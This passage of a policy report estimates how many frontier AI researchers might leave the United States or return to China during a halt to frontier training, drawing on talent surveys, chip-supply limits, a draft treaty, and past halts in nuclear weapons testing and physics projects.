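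Canada has budgeted more than Britain. Its November 2025 budget included C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad, and promised a faster immigration route for people with American H-1B visas. Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton have strong AI institutes and are close enough to the United States for people to keep in touch with colleagues and family there. As with the British fund, most of the money is for academic posts. A researcher who left Anthropic for one of these posts would find good students, but far less pay and compute.

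The European Union announced €500 million in May 2025 under the slogan "Choose Europe", mostly for scientific fellowships and long grants. Applications from the United States for the European Research Council's largest grants then rose sharply, but only to about a hundred across all fields of science. Frontier researchers might be more interested in Mistral, a Paris company that trains its own large models. Europe also has JUPITER, one of the larger public supercomputers, in Germany. Many research groups share its roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips.

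Singapore's Overseas Networks and Expertise Pass is for people at the top of their field. It lasts five years and allows the holder to work for several companies at once and their spouse to work. Applicants generally qualify if they earn at least S$30,000 a month, and nearly every frontier researcher earns more than that. Singapore is politically comfortable for people with ties to both the United States and China. However, it has little spare land or electricity, so companies tend to build their largest data centres across the border in Malaysia.

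The Gulf states come closest to matching the whole package of residence, pay and computing power. The United Arab Emirates offers ten-year residence and no income tax, and a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi has trained its own family of models, called Falcon. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Paying 200 researchers $2.5 million each a year would cost $500 million, well under the price of the chips in either authorisation. People have reasons not to move there, including climate and politics, and no published data show frontier researchers going in large numbers.

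The next table gives guesses of how many of 5,000 frontier researchers would move from the United States to any country except China over two years. The rows with layoffs assume that companies dismiss a fifth of them, or 1,000 people. If 20 to 40% of those people hold temporary visas and a quarter of the visa holders fail to find a new sponsor, 50 to 100 would have to leave, and others would choose to.

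| Type of halt | Companies keep paying | Companies dismiss a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual halt | 50–100 | 100–250 |
| One-sided American halt | 250–500 | 400–750 |

The rows differ more than the columns because most frontier researchers could find some job in the United States, but under a one-sided halt they could do their old work only abroad.

### Would frontier research follow the researchers?

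Opponents of a pause have argued since at least 2023 that it would push capability research into countries with looser rules. They say some governments will stay out of any agreement, because every government has a strong economic and military reason to do so. Those governments would recruit from the countries that stopped, and the researchers who accept would tend to be the ones who worry least about safety. Some could stay home and work on computers in a country outside the agreement. As chips get cheaper, the agreement would also become harder to enforce each year. Opponents conclude that less careful people would end up doing dangerous research, out of sight of the governments that tried to stop it.

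The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty discussed earlier, concedes that so few people can advance frontier AI that a country outside the agreement would gain disproportionately from recruiting even a few of them. Like Amodei, it expects a leading country that halted alone to lose its lead. But it argues that researchers can do little without chips, which a coalition could control.

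The supply chain makes this plausible. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory these chips use. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, nobody outside could make comparable chips. The coalition would also check what remote customers did with chips inside its borders, and existing chips elsewhere would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

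This works better against future chips than against those already abroad. Companies commonly expect a chip to last five or six years, so most of the chips outside the coalition would outlast a two-year halt. The 35,000 chips authorised for G42 are each roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so together they equal almost 90,000 H100s. At 40% of their theoretical speed, they would take roughly a month to perform 10²⁶ floating-point operations, about the scale of the largest training runs of 2025, and about eight hours to pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ for a single run.

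The team considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join the agreement. It expects most to join because they depend on trade with the United States or China, and it proposes sanctions or visa bans for those that refuse. The Gulf states buy their best chips under American licences, which gives Washington a lot of influence over them. In a mutual halt, with China enforcing the same rules, a Gulf government would have no obvious alternative supplier. If only the United States halted, that government could turn to Chinese companies, and Washington would lose most of this influence.

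The value of a researcher in a non-party country therefore depends on how many chips are already there. The MIRI draft cites a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, engineers two years behind the frontier need nine times as much compute as the leaders to get the same result. Experienced recruits could close much of that gap in their first months. The table shows how long a run of 10²⁶ operations would take on H100 chips at 40% of full speed, and how long the equivalent run would take with methods nine times as efficient.

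| Chips available | Before the recruits arrive | With methods nine times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 years | 9 years |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 10 months | 1 month |
| 100,000 | 1 month | 3 days |

Experienced recruits make no practical difference to a large pretraining run in a country with only 100 chips. They matter most to a country with between 1,000 and 10,000 chips, where they could make an infeasible run feasible. A country with 100,000 chips could do the run without them, though it might well waste several attempts. The calculation covers only the final run, and companies also use a lot of compute on experiments beforehand.

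Researchers with very few chips could still try to invent better methods, but this would be slow. If efficiency improves threefold a year, closing a hundredfold gap in compute takes about four years. If it improves by 50% a year, which may be more realistic for people who cannot test their ideas at scale, it takes about eleven. The MIRI team similarly expects that a country with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

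A country could get around the shortage faster by starting from an existing model. Several Chinese and American companies publish the weights of strong models, and anyone who has downloaded them can train them further. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit for such training in about three days. So a non-party country with few chips might gain more from hiring reinforcement learning specialists than pretraining specialists, whose work needs the largest clusters.

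Rules on people could fill some of the gaps that rules on chips leave. The MIRI draft's research ban would still apply to people who move abroad, and the team wants anyone who moves to do banned research to know that they risk arrest. The Commerce Department set a partial precedent in October 2022, when it barred American citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Some companies in China quickly lost American staff.

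A rule like that applies to citizens wherever they live, but it has less power over people who were only visitors. If the United States and China had joined the halt and India had not, an Indian researcher whose H-1B ended could go home to Bengaluru and lawfully continue the work there. Sending dismissed visa holders home could therefore work against a halt, and the proposal to abolish the grace period would send them home faster. Letting them stay in the United States and work for any employer until the halt ended would be safer.

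The MIRI team also proposes funded posts in safer research for former AI developers, partly so that rogue states would have to pay more to hire them. If a research ban left 3,000 to 4,000 people needing other work, paying each of them $500,000 a year would cost $1.5 to $2 billion annually. A Gulf fund could still outbid that for 50 people, but it would find it harder to hire several hundred without other governments noticing, especially if it also needed tens of thousands of chips.

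## Would Chinese researchers in the United States return to China?

Most of the Chinese researchers doing leading AI work in the United States in 2019 were still there in 2025. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers (people who took their first degree at a university in China) who were at US institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere.

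Throughout those six years, the strongest AI models came from American companies, but a halt could change that. If the United States alone stopped training, China would become the main place to do frontier work. If both countries stopped, China would not have that advantage, and researchers would choose between the countries mostly based on pay, family and visas.

### What happened to the 100 researchers

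Sheehan and Zhuang work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. They took their list of researchers from the Global AI Talent Tracker, published in 2020 by the Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the United States and China. The tracker's staff randomly selected 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They then used LinkedIn and personal websites to find where the papers' 675 authors had studied and worked. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were at institutions headquartered in the United States.

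Ten departures among 100 people in six years is about 1.7% a year. With so few people, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 5% to 18% for the true share who returned over the six years. The real range is probably wider, because coauthors may move together.

The sample also differs from the group that a halt would affect. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work at companies, 40 are professors, and 6 are finishing doctorates or are postdocs, so frontier researchers are a minority. Nobody in the sample arrived after 2019, and recent arrivals are more likely to be on temporary visas. Because the study classified researchers by where their employer is headquartered, someone who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would presumably still count as being at a US institution.

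Older data also show that most Chinese doctoral graduates stayed in the United States. The stay rate is the share of foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers still working in a country after a given number of years. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found a five-year stay rate of 91% among Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States, with no sign of decline through 2018. For Chinese doctoral graduates in all of science and engineering, Simon reports five-year rates of 85 to 95% from the early 2000s to the late 2010s. Of those who graduated between 2017 and 2019, 83% were still in the country in 2023.

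The ten people who went to Chinese institutions did unusually well there. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote influential papers during his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and started Moonshot AI in 2023. By the end of 2025 Moonshot had raised more than a billion dollars, and many American start-ups were building on its Kimi models. If one researcher in a hundred can do that, a stay rate of 87% is a poor measure of how much expertise a country has lost.

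### Why more of China's researchers now work at home

Fewer Chinese researchers leave China than used to. In the 2019 sample, 56% of the Chinese-origin authors worked at US institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. When the Paulson Institute repeated its study with papers from NeurIPS 2022, Chinese-origin researchers had risen from 29% of all authors to nearly half, and the share of all authors working at Chinese institutions had risen from 11% to 28%.

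The newest figures come from Ma and Yang (2026), who took over the project for Carnegie's China centre and published *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* in September. They used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, a much larger sample than before. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the data came from OpenReview, where researchers enter their own career histories, and that people checked the results. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the exact shares for each country. The last row of the table adds Ma and Yang's four-percentage-point rise to an earlier Paulson Institute figure.

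| Share of leading AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Work in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| US-based researchers who are Chinese-origin | 38% | About 42% |

The increase from 57% to 69% could have happened without researchers returning from the United States, because a student who takes a doctorate at Tsinghua and joins DeepSeek also raises the figure. Ma and Yang think more Chinese researchers are staying in China because jobs there are easier to find and American visas are harder to get. Meanwhile, the Chinese-origin share of researchers in the United States rose.

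IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) misreads another of the study's numbers when it reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States, one researcher moved the other way. The ratio compares Chinese-origin researchers in the United States with American-origin researchers in China, so it doesn't count Chinese researchers who return home. It was 46 to 1 in 2022. At 30 to 1, the sample would contain only about 50 American-origin researchers working in China.

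The study's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States and net loss of 1,729 for China also need careful interpretation. They roughly match the difference between the number of people who work in each country and the number who took their first degree there. If Ma and Yang calculated them this way, the figures cover moves made over whole careers, many of them a decade or more ago.

An independent analysis by *The Economist* found a shift in the same direction. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 had begun their careers in China, compared with 29% in 2019. But the conference accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so its authors are a less select group. Both analyses also depend on who publishes, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they train their models, so the counts probably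 miss many of the people a halt would affect most.

Other evidence on the staff of American frontier companies is patchy. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) reports that *The Economist* found 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, and that a leaked list showed half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. If 15 to 40% of 5,000 frontier researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin, they number 750 to 2,000.

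### Who has gone back recently, and what employers pay

Several well-known researchers have returned since 2025. Wu Yonghui, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, left to run basic AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, the company behind WeChat. A few prominent departures can make news without much changing the overall rate at which researchers return.

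Chinese companies are also recruiting students before they settle in America. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes the recruiting booths that ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou ran at NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering ByteDance said frontier work was now possible in China too. A doctoral student at the University of Texas guessed that 70% of the AI researchers around them stayed in the United States and 30% went back.

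That is one student's impression. But new graduates would plausibly leave more often than the established researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed, since they have no house, vested shares or green card to give up. *The Economist*'s data also suggest that people trained abroad have become more likely to return. *The Great AI Return* (2026) reports that only 12% of Chinese AI researchers with overseas graduate degrees returned to China in 2019, and that the share was higher by 2025.

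Returns have been increasing across the sciences for much longer. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* counts 31 scientists who returned in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, though the number of Chinese scientists abroad also grew a great deal over those years. The total is nearly 10,000, more than half of them from the United States.

Pay still mostly favours staying in the United States. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports that pay packages in Silicon Valley are often double or triple those at China's big technology companies. The gap may be closing for the most sought-after researchers. *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says headhunters in Beijing have offered Silicon Valley-level pay to Chinese-born staff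 at Meta, Google and OpenAI. Stan adds that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to retain them.

The researcher in the earlier example earns $0.5 million a year in cash and $2 million in equity. If American packages are worth two to three times as much as Chinese ones, the same person could expect about $0.8 to $1.25 million a year in China. The American job would pay less than that only if its equity fell below about 17 to 38% of its original value. The earlier guess was that shares would keep 30 to 70% of their value in a two-year mutual halt, so most people would still earn more by staying, especially since Chinese companies' shares would fall too. If all American companies stopped while China continued, their shares might keep only 10 to 40%, the earlier guess for a company that stopped alone. The Chinese offer could then be higher, and Chinese companies, with fewer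 competitors and rising shares, could afford to raise it.

### What the Chinese government offers

A returnee programme is a Chinese government scheme that offers money, posts or housing to researchers who come back from abroad. The best known is the Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008. *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, describes how local governments raced to add their own schemes, and how the state also appeals to status, cultural identity and the wish to take part in national development.

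The youth branch of the Thousand Talents plan, which started a few years after the plan itself, was for scientists under 40 with research experience abroad. It typically gave each of them 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) personally and 1 to 3 million yuan for research. Officials stopped advertising the plan in 2018, after American investigators began to treat membership as a warning sign, but similar grants for young scientists continue under another name.

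Qiming is a newer scheme that recruits for industry. It usually requires a doctorate and work experience abroad, according to a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. One of its headhunters said semiconductor specialists were a priority in Jiangsu province because of American limits on chip exports. Reuters reported in 2023 that Qiming offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, or about $420,000 to $700,000, along with help to buy a home. That would be a large sum for a professor but at most about three months' pay for the researcher in the example. Government schemes would therefore matter more to academics and founders than to senior staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, whose pay would have to come from the Chinese company that hired them.

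It is less clear whether the schemes attract the best people. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Shi, Liu and Wang examined early recruits to the youth branch of Thousand Talents. Before they returned, the recruits were very good but, as a group, below the top tier of their contemporaries. Afterwards they published more than similar scientists who had stayed abroad. The gain was mostly in papers on which they were the last author, who in many sciences is the head of the laboratory. Shi and colleagues attributed the gain to more funding and bigger teams.

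Returnees seem to have become stronger over time. The Stanford analysis found that between 2003 and 2022, top performers among US-based Chinese scientists became about three percentage points more likely to return than weaker ones. Returnees also improved the work of their local collaborators. However, CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* argues that the American loss is less clear-cut than people usually assume.

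A young scientist who gets a laboratory and a team in Shanghai gains independence that is hard to find in an American university. AI may not follow the same pattern, because a frontier researcher also needs a lot of computing power, and American companies have far more advanced chips. A mutual halt with a cap on compute would reduce that advantage, since nobody could use the chips for record-sized training runs.

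Since October 2025, China's K visa has let young foreign science and technology graduates enter without a job offer from a Chinese employer. Chinese citizens don't need it, but it could help some Chinese-born researchers who became Americans, since China does not recognise dual nationality and they would need a visa to return. So far China's new visa and research grants have drawn few foreign AI researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

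### How much China needs returnees

In their 2025 study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on five papers from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, often only about a year, and most of them had since returned to China. The study relied on publication records, so it could have missed some time abroad, such as a master's degree that led to no papers.

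Later work by Hoover and Stanford reached a similar conclusion. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports that China now produces frontier researchers who never trained, worked or published abroad, and also draws back people who spent years at American institutions. The Hoover study concludes that the United States can't close the gap in AI talent through visa curbs or export controls alone.

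China could therefore keep a frontier workforce going during a halt without anyone coming home. It would gain most from the return of the few researchers who have run training on very large clusters. Chinese companies have had less chance to learn this because American export controls limit their supply of chips. Those limits would also prevent them from using all of a returnee's experience straight away, even if the United States had stopped training and they had not. Returnees could still help with reinforcement learning, data and efficiency, which need less hardware.

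### Suspicion and visa trouble

Some researchers leave the United States because they feel unwelcome. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to charges against some Chinese-born academics, often over undisclosed links with Chinese institutions. Many cases failed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which prosecutors dropped in January 2022. The department ended the initiative a month later. Other cases were well founded, such as that of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, who was convicted.

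Surveys from the time found widespread fear. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023) and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and about 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, and judging by Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, far fewer left than thought about it.

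Visa problems add to the pressure. A 2020 proclamation bars entry to graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that the US government links to the Chinese military. 凤凰网 reports that Ma wants the government to withdraw it because American progress depends heavily on talent from China. In 2025 the Trump administration began revoking some Chinese students' visas. IANS notes that the talent data may not reflect the newest restrictions yet, because most of the people counted decided where to study years ago.

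A company's politics can also drive people out, though not necessarily to China. The physicist Yao Shunyu (not the Yao Shunyu at Tencent) left Anthropic in 2025, partly because of its hostile statements about China, and joined Google DeepMind. Under a US-only halt, he could not have continued frontier work by moving to another American company, and China might have looked more attractive.

Enforcing a halt could increase suspicion of Chinese-born researchers. If American officials carried out the interviews and job tracking in the MIRI draft treaty and focused on Chinese-born staff, they might push out some who would otherwise have stayed. Applying the same rules to everyone in a restricted job would avoid some of this, although Chinese citizens would probably still get more attention.

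### Whether researchers could leave China again

A mutual halt would also leave staff at Chinese laboratories without their usual work. By the earlier estimate, China has 1,200 to 3,000 frontier researchers, and probably few of them would end up unemployed. The country has about 51,000 active AI researchers, according to figures from the research-data company Digital Science cited by 凤凰网, so frontier staff are only about 2 to 6% of the field. Some could move to universities, state-owned telecoms companies, or state-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Government plans to spread AI through the rest of the economy would also create jobs using existing models. But state employers usually pay much less than ByteDance, so some researchers would look abroad.

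The Chinese government could stop many AI researchers in China from leaving. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel overseas. China had for years applied similar limits to nuclear scientists, important university researchers and heads of state companies. In September, officials extended the approval rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short holidays, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (2026). People covered by the rule can still travel with approval, but the list is expected to grow.

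Chinese officials were worried about losing technology to American buyers, and in April China had blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus. A new regulation on entry and exit took effect on 15 September. Associated Press' *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026) explains that people who break technology-export rules in ways that endanger industrial or technological security can be barred from leaving China. Citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can also be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes officials who say that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear.

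These limits would hold Chinese frontier staff at home far more firmly than any contract could hold researchers in California. But they might also deter researchers in the United States who are considering a return. Someone who moved to Beijing for a two-year halt might not be allowed to leave when training resumed, and their spouse and children could be stuck too. According to InternetUA's account of the Bloomberg report, young people may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving for good.

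Restrictions on both sides would also reduce the flow of know-how. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore, expects famous researchers and founders to keep moving between the countries, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs find it harder. Li says "the tacit layer" of know-how stops moving as a result. A halt would probably add to this effect, because ambitious young people would have less reason to go abroad if nobody there was training new models.

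### How many might go under each kind of halt

The next table gives guesses for the 750 to 2,000 Chinese-origin frontier researchers in the United States over a two-year halt. The low end of the first row is roughly the rate in Sheehan and Zhuang's study, about 3% over two years. The high end doubles it to allow for better jobs in China and more visa trouble since the study.

| Situation | Share who move to China | Number of people |
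|---|---|---|
| No halt | 3–7% | 20–140 |
| Mutual halt, companies keep paying | 3–8% | 20–160 |
| Mutual halt, companies dismiss a fifth of staff | 6–12% | 45–240 |
| One-sided US halt, companies keep paying | 10–25% | 75–500 |
| One-sided US halt, companies dismiss a fifth of staff | 15–35% | 110–700 |

A mutual halt with continued pay looks much like no halt because it would remove both a reason to leave and a reason to stay. Neither ByteDance nor Google could offer frontier work. Researchers who had stayed in America mainly for their careers, and who had ageing parents in China, would give up less by going home. Others, with a house, a spouse with a job and children at an American school, would have no particular reason to move. The figures could be too low if the halt had no end date, since people who might wait two years for frontier work would be less willing to wait ten.

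Layoffs would increase the number who return because Chinese citizens on an H-1B would have at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, and China is the one country certain to admit them.

If only the United States halted frontier training, China would offer the work that drew many of these researchers to America. No study has measured how researchers respond to such a change, and the 10 to 25% estimate is the weakest guess in the table. Sheehan argues that Chinese researchers went to the United States because it was the only place to do the best AI research, and that this is no longer true. If he is right about their motives, the true figure could be above the range. However, China's shortage of advanced chips, lower pay and travel limits would all discourage researchers from returning.

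A US ban on frontier work in China modeled on the 2022 rule on advanced chip production would not cover Chinese citizens on temporary visas, who would be the easiest to recruit. Offering them permanent residence early in a halt would give them a reason to stay and bring them under the ban.

Permanent residents who went home for family reasons could also have trouble returning to the United States. A green card normally stops being valid for re-entry after a year abroad unless the holder has obtained a special permit, which lasts up to two years. The US government could relax this rule for the length of a halt. More people might then go to China for a while, but more of them could come back when training resumed, provided the Chinese government let them leave.

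## What happened to scientists when earlier programmes were stopped?

Frontier AI researchers have never been through a halt lasting several years, but scientists in other fields have. Governments have halted nuclear tests, cancelled a giant particle accelerator and cut off funding for stem-cell and virus research, and the collapse of the Soviet Union left its scientists with almost no pay. These scientists earned far less than AI researchers do, and some of the stops ended one source of funding without banning the work. These cases are still a better guide to a long halt than the AI pauses of 2026, which ended within weeks.

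### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons for a year from 31 October. The stop could be extended year by year while the two sides negotiated a treaty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to negotiate but not to a moratorium. The Soviet Union kept testing until early November, and then neither side tested for almost three years. This case comes closest to a mutual halt. Both rivals kept their existing weapons, and nobody knew when testing would resume.

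Scientists at two government laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and its younger rival Livermore in California, designed American nuclear weapons. In the mid-1950s, experts had judged that a stop of about two and a half years would not seriously damage the programme, but that the harm would then build up quickly. The fullest account of what followed is William Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). Ogle, a Los Alamos physicist who helped to run the tests, interviewed more than 70 participants. His closeness to the testers may have influenced his view of the damage.

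Eisenhower wrote to the laboratory directors asking their staff to carry on with the same vigour. He also told the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the laboratories, to keep them healthy. Willard Libby, the commission's acting chairman, had already suggested that staff could analyse a backlog of results from recent tests, and that weapons scientists could spend part of their time on basic research so that they did not become too narrow. Libby also wanted the directors to keep their plans confidential, so that staff would not think a stop was imminent.

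Norris Bradbury, who ran Los Alamos, thought a moratorium might do his laboratory good, because routine design work left people little time to think. But he warned that after a couple of years the laboratory's purpose would no longer be obvious. Edward Teller at Livermore opposed the moratorium and looked for projects that would keep his staff in practice. Between them, the laboratories worked on nuclear rocket engines, a nuclear-powered missile engine, controlled fusion, and a scheme to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions. They also studied how to detect secret Soviet tests. Inspectors of an AI halt would need former frontier researchers to do similar work.

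How well scientists fared during the nuclear test moratorium depended on whether they had other work that used their skills. One Los Alamos team measured the fireballs of explosions. Its members were mostly astrophysicists at heart, and they had so many unsolved problems that tests had been getting in their way. Another team measured how fast the nuclear reaction built up inside a bomb. It split in two, some members moved to rocket reactors, and the most senior became advisers. For a while Los Alamos was in danger of losing the ability to make that measurement. A third team, which had made very detailed measurements of the inside of hydrogen bombs, had no comparable work to turn to, and its morale was very poor by the end of the moratorium.

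Ogle thought the biggest single loss was a group of about 60 people, mostly military staff, who had organised the Pacific tests. They asked each team of experimenters what it needed and arranged the transport and facilities. The group disappeared in the summer of 1959 because it had nothing to organise. The closest equivalent at an AI company might be the people who schedule large training runs and keep the clusters working. A company focused on keeping its famous researchers could easily overlook them.

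There is less evidence about individual scientists. Time's *The Atom* describes frustration at both laboratories and says some specialists began drifting into other fields. Frank Shelton, a senior scientist in the Defense Department's nuclear programme, resigned to work for an aircraft company but returned as a contractor when testing resumed, according to his *Reflections of a Nuclear Weaponeer* (1992). Early in the moratorium, an assessment from Los Alamos warned that recovering the skills of 1958 might take a year or two, because people were moving to other work that they would not easily leave.

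The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961 and fired 45 tests in 65 days, evidently after careful preparation. The United States carried out an underground test in Nevada two weeks later, but didn't resume atmospheric testing over the Pacific until April 1962 because it had dismantled most of its equipment there. The foreword to Ogle's book describes the return to testing as "technically agonizing". Livermore had kept studying underground explosions during the moratorium, which presumably helps explain why testing resumed so much sooner in Nevada.

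Weapons scientists had few other places to do the same work, and the government kept paying them. An AI researcher can find another technology job nearby and may lose millions of dollars in share value during a halt. AI companies would therefore probably find it harder to keep their researchers than Los Alamos did.

### The end of American testing in 1992

The United States resumed nuclear testing in 1961 and continued until 23 September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month moratorium, which successive presidents extended for more than 30 years. Scientists who expected a short stop in 1992 were wrong by decades, and AI researchers might remember this if a government promised them a brief halt.

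The government's main response was the Stockpile Stewardship Program, in which scientists check ageing weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In the late 1990s officials planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on it for ten years. Much of this replacement work was scientifically interesting, but the Cold War had ended, the military was not asking for new weapons, and the workforce still shrank.

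Congress became worried enough to set up a commission under a retired admiral, Henry Chiles. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999) visited the sites and received survey answers from 5,733 of the 10,700 workers it contacted. The eight weapons facilities had cut about 23% of their staff since 1993, mostly by offering early retirement and hiring few people. Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers for its weapons divisions between 1993 and 1996, while more than 400 left. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee hired 60 and lost more than 1,200.

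The result was an old workforce. More than 34% of weapons staff were over 50, compared with slightly over 20% of American scientists and engineers. More than 60% of the nuclear designers at the two laboratories were between 50 and 65. New designers needed to work alongside experienced ones for at least five years to become fully capable, and the commission feared that the older designers would retire before training enough successors.

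Hiring had become difficult because the laboratories had gone so long without recruiting that many engineering students no longer knew about them. Those who did know thought the work offered little chance to design anything. Software companies paid better, and some new recruits spent long periods on unrelated tasks while they waited for security clearance. Existing staff doubted that the government would keep the programme going. In the survey, job security was consistently among the three things they cared about most.

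In its 12 recommendations, the commission urged the president and Congress to say clearly and repeatedly that the work mattered, and asked for the companies that ran the sites to have more freedom over pay and hiring. It also proposed paying retirees to teach their successors and keeping a small reserve of former weapons workers who could return in an emergency. An AI company could copy the reserve cheaply, for example by paying departed researchers a retainer to come back when training resumes.

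Morale and staffing in the US nuclear weapons programme took years to recover. The Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) still found deep morale and personnel problems. The outlook had improved by 2005, when *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found the contractors' methods of recruiting and keeping critical staff generally effective.

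A two-year AI halt would be too short for retirements to matter much, and AI researchers are far younger than bomb designers were. The hiring gap is more relevant. If companies stopped recruiting for pretraining teams during a halt, students would presumably choose other subjects, as engineers did in the 1990s. The companies might not notice the shortage until they needed new people.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

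The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, in a ring-shaped tunnel about 87 km long near Waxahachie, Texas. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, when it was about 20% complete and had cost more than $2 billion. AIP's *It's Over* (1993) quotes Senator J. Bennett Johnston, one of the project's chief supporters, as saying it "cannot be revived", so the scientists had no reason to wait for it to restart.

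The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) employed about 2,000 people at the end, about 200 of them scientists, according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*. Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995) reports that the last of its 190 physicists with doctorates left in June 1995, 20 months after the cancellation. Both articles cite a 1994 survey by the journal *Science*, which found that about half of the scientists had left the field.

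The last physicist to leave, Fred Gilman, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Jim Dunlea found a job at a consulting firm whose president was a physicist, and soon worked on information systems for the Boston investment company Fidelity. He told Physics Today that it had been hard to explain to employers what he could do. George Yost, who had led part of the project, taught himself a programming language and looked for contract work while hoping to return to physics.

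Officials tried to find another use for the site. They received 30 or 40 ideas and reviewed nine proposals in detail, but had no money to carry any of them out. The government set aside $65 million for a cancer-treatment centre, but the Texas legislature then refused to pay its running costs. The main beneficiaries were some Texas schools, which were due to receive about $2 million worth of furniture, office equipment and portable classrooms.

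The obvious alternative abroad was the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The Scientist's *Notebook* reports that American physicists were already looking to it after the cancellation. Many eventually worked there, but it did not start running until 2008, too late for those who needed a salary in 1994.

If an AI company dismissed its training staff, they would be in a similar position but would find jobs more easily. Businesses wanted very few particle physicists for their knowledge of particles, but many would want people who understand AI models, which would still be on sale during a halt. More of the dismissed researchers would probably stay in AI, even if few of them trained large models.

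### Soviet science after 1991

In the late 1980s the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had about a quarter of the world's scientists and engineers. When the Soviet state collapsed in 1991, their funding disappeared, though nobody banned their work. Salaries fell to a few dollars a month in some places, laboratories ran short of supplies, and some institutes occasionally lost telephone and water service. The crisis lasted most of the 1990s, and nobody could say when public funding would recover.

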